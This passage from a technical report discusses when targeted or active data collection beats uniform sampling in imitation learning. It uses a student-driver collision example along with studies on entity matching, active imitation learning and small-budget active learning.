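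The model trained on the original dataset had less than half the average precision of the models trained with active learning, even though that dataset contains every known match in the training pool and slightly more labeled pairs in total. Its non-matches were less useful. Mussmann and colleagues confirmed this by training a model on all the matches and randomly chosen non-matches, which gave an average precision of 22.2 percent. Active learning did better with fewer matches because it also found non-matches that the model could easily mistake for matches.

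For the student driver, the equivalent is an episode that nearly ends in a collision. In the first example, 47 of the 67 targeted episodes end safely, but they may show where the student's driving changes from safe to unsafe. If so, counting only the collisions undervalues the targeted data. An imitator that learned only from 20 collisions and some uneventful crossings might collide far too often in the situations between them.

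Selecting similar pairs just once also achieved much of the gain. This is like a developer deciding in advance to record more cut-ins, without any feedback from the imitator. Repeated selection had a larger advantage on a second task, finding sentences that answer a question. Uncertainty sampling reached 20.1 percent average precision on that task, compared with 8.2 percent for the single selection and 1.3 percent for random selection.

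These tests were in one respect easier than searching for collisions, because the pairs already existed and similar wording was a good initial clue to which ones matched. A developer looking for the student's collisions has to create each condition and may have no comparable clue. Mussmann and colleagues also simulated the labeling with existing labels and assumed that most unlabeled pairs were not matches.

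### How far theory supports choosing examples

*Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) analyzes a learner that can run a simulator freely but must request as few actions as possible from the expert. In favorable problems, the number of requests needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

A simple case shows where such a saving can come from. Suppose the student always brakes when the gap to another car is below a threshold between 0 and 50 meters. A learner that queries the midpoint of the remaining range each time can locate the threshold to within 5 centimeters in 10 queries. Randomly chosen distances would require on the order of 1,000.

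How much targeted sampling saves depends on how many possibilities each answer rules out. If the student collides in only one of 1,000 small regions of conditions, and behavior elsewhere gives no hint of which one, a learner that tries a new region every time still needs about 500 attempts on average. Judah and colleagues cite proofs that no active method can improve on ordinary learning in every problem. In the worst case, their own algorithm for a policy that uses the same rule at every step can need T times as many requests as ordinary imitation, where T is the number of steps in an episode.

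They also warn against treating all states as equally important. A learner that does so while learning to ride a bicycle will ask what to do even when a fall is unavoidable. The same problem can arise with driving conditions. If the second car will hit the student whatever the student does, a demonstration adds a collision to the data but gives little information about how the student causes or avoids one.

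### Small and large budgets

The error $a/n$ becomes unrealistic when there is very little data. It makes the error infinite when an outcome has no examples, so the first few examples of any outcome look extremely valuable. A match rate can't fall below zero. A curve that respects this limit is

$$\text{error}=\frac{b}{b+n},$$

which starts at 1 and falls to one half after $b$ examples. If $b=20$ for both the 99 percent outcome and the 1 percent outcome, the lowest average error comes from recording no rare examples at all until the budget reaches about 180 episodes. The best share of rare examples exceeds 1 percent only after about 200. With fewer episodes than that, each example of ordinary driving improves the average more.

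This early advantage of ordinary driving disappears if each rare episode counts 100 times as much, and an even split is then best from the start. A small budget is therefore a reason to delay targeting if the developer cares about average performance, but not if the model is meant to reproduce collisions.

*Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) shows a similar reversal in theory and in image classification. In one of its examples, 80 percent of cases are easy, and the error on them falls exponentially with the number of easy examples. The other 20 percent need ten times as many examples to reach the same error. With $n$ examples in natural proportions, shifting a little more data toward the easy cases reduces the total error at a rate of $0.8e^{-0.8n}$, while shifting it toward the hard ones reduces it at a rate of $0.02e^{-0.02n}$, so favoring the easy cases is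 better only when $n$ is small.

Extra easy examples are 18 times as valuable as extra hard ones at $n=1$, but hard ones become more valuable at about $n=4.7$. By $n=10$ they are 61 times as valuable, because there is almost nothing left to learn about the easy cases. These numbers come from a simplified model, and the reversal depends on the shape of the learning curve. If error fell exactly as $a/n$, extra hard examples would be better at every $n$.

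In experiments by Hacohen and colleagues, a method that chose typical but varied images beat random selection when each round added only 1 to 10 labels per class on average. Methods that chose uncertain images did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse. Poor estimates of uncertainty don't fully explain this, because choosing the most uncertain images still gave poor results when the estimates came from a network trained on every label. With larger labeling budgets, uncertain images became the better choice. The same reversal occurred when some classes were much rarer than others.

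These results support starting with broad coverage and targeting later. SGDA first collects 200 uniform demonstrations, and *Mulligan* first uses evenly spread starting states. The right time to switch depends on the task, and Hacohen and colleagues leave open how to find it. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes testing one small-budget strategy and one large-budget strategy against random selection, then choosing the type of strategy from the results.

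### Conditions for and against targeting

Targeted sampling has the best chance of an advantage under these conditions:

- The failures are concentrated. In *Mulligan*, a quarter of the starting states accounted for 95 percent of one policy's failures.
- The expert's time is expensive. On the Quora task, uncertainty sampling with 16,640 labels slightly outperformed a single selection of 232,100 similar pairs, a 14-fold saving in labels.
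- The search is cheap. Zha and colleagues tested each simulated policy in about 4,000 trials, which would be impractical on a physical robot. In their real-world tests, they used about 15 trials per policy.
- The developer can control the environment. *Mulligan* requires someone to place the objects, and its researchers note that a robot working alone might have to choose among whatever starting states arise.
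- Rare outcomes matter more than their frequency suggests. In the book-review test, the mix chosen for the worse-predicted genre gave that genre a lower error on average than natural proportions did, without raising the overall error.

Other conditions reduce the advantage or remove it:

- The outcome is too rare for the search to find. Mussmann and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Attenberg and Provost in which active learning lost to a method that could draw directly from the rare class, mainly because it was hard to find useful examples to start from. SGDA's match rate also dropped sharply when hard braking became rare.
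- Nobody has named the outcome. The search for any departure from ordinary driving never reproduced three of the human-derived expert's rare outcomes, even though all three counted as departures.
- Data is already ample. In *Mulligan*'s pen and nut tasks, targeted collection improved the robot's grasping in early rounds, but uniform collection caught up once both had enough data.
- Common cases dominate the score. Rolf and colleagues found that average error barely changed over a wide range of group shares, while the errors on individual groups changed considerably.

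Selecting data can help even when there is plenty of it. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained real robots on a few real demonstrations and simulated ones drawn from a large pool. Using a selected subset of the simulated demonstrations instead of the entire pool raised success rates by 35 to 80 percentage points on three tasks. Much of the pool may have been redundant or specific to the simulator. Collecting more data uniformly can make targeting unnecessary only if it keeps adding examples relevant to the conditions in which the policy will act.
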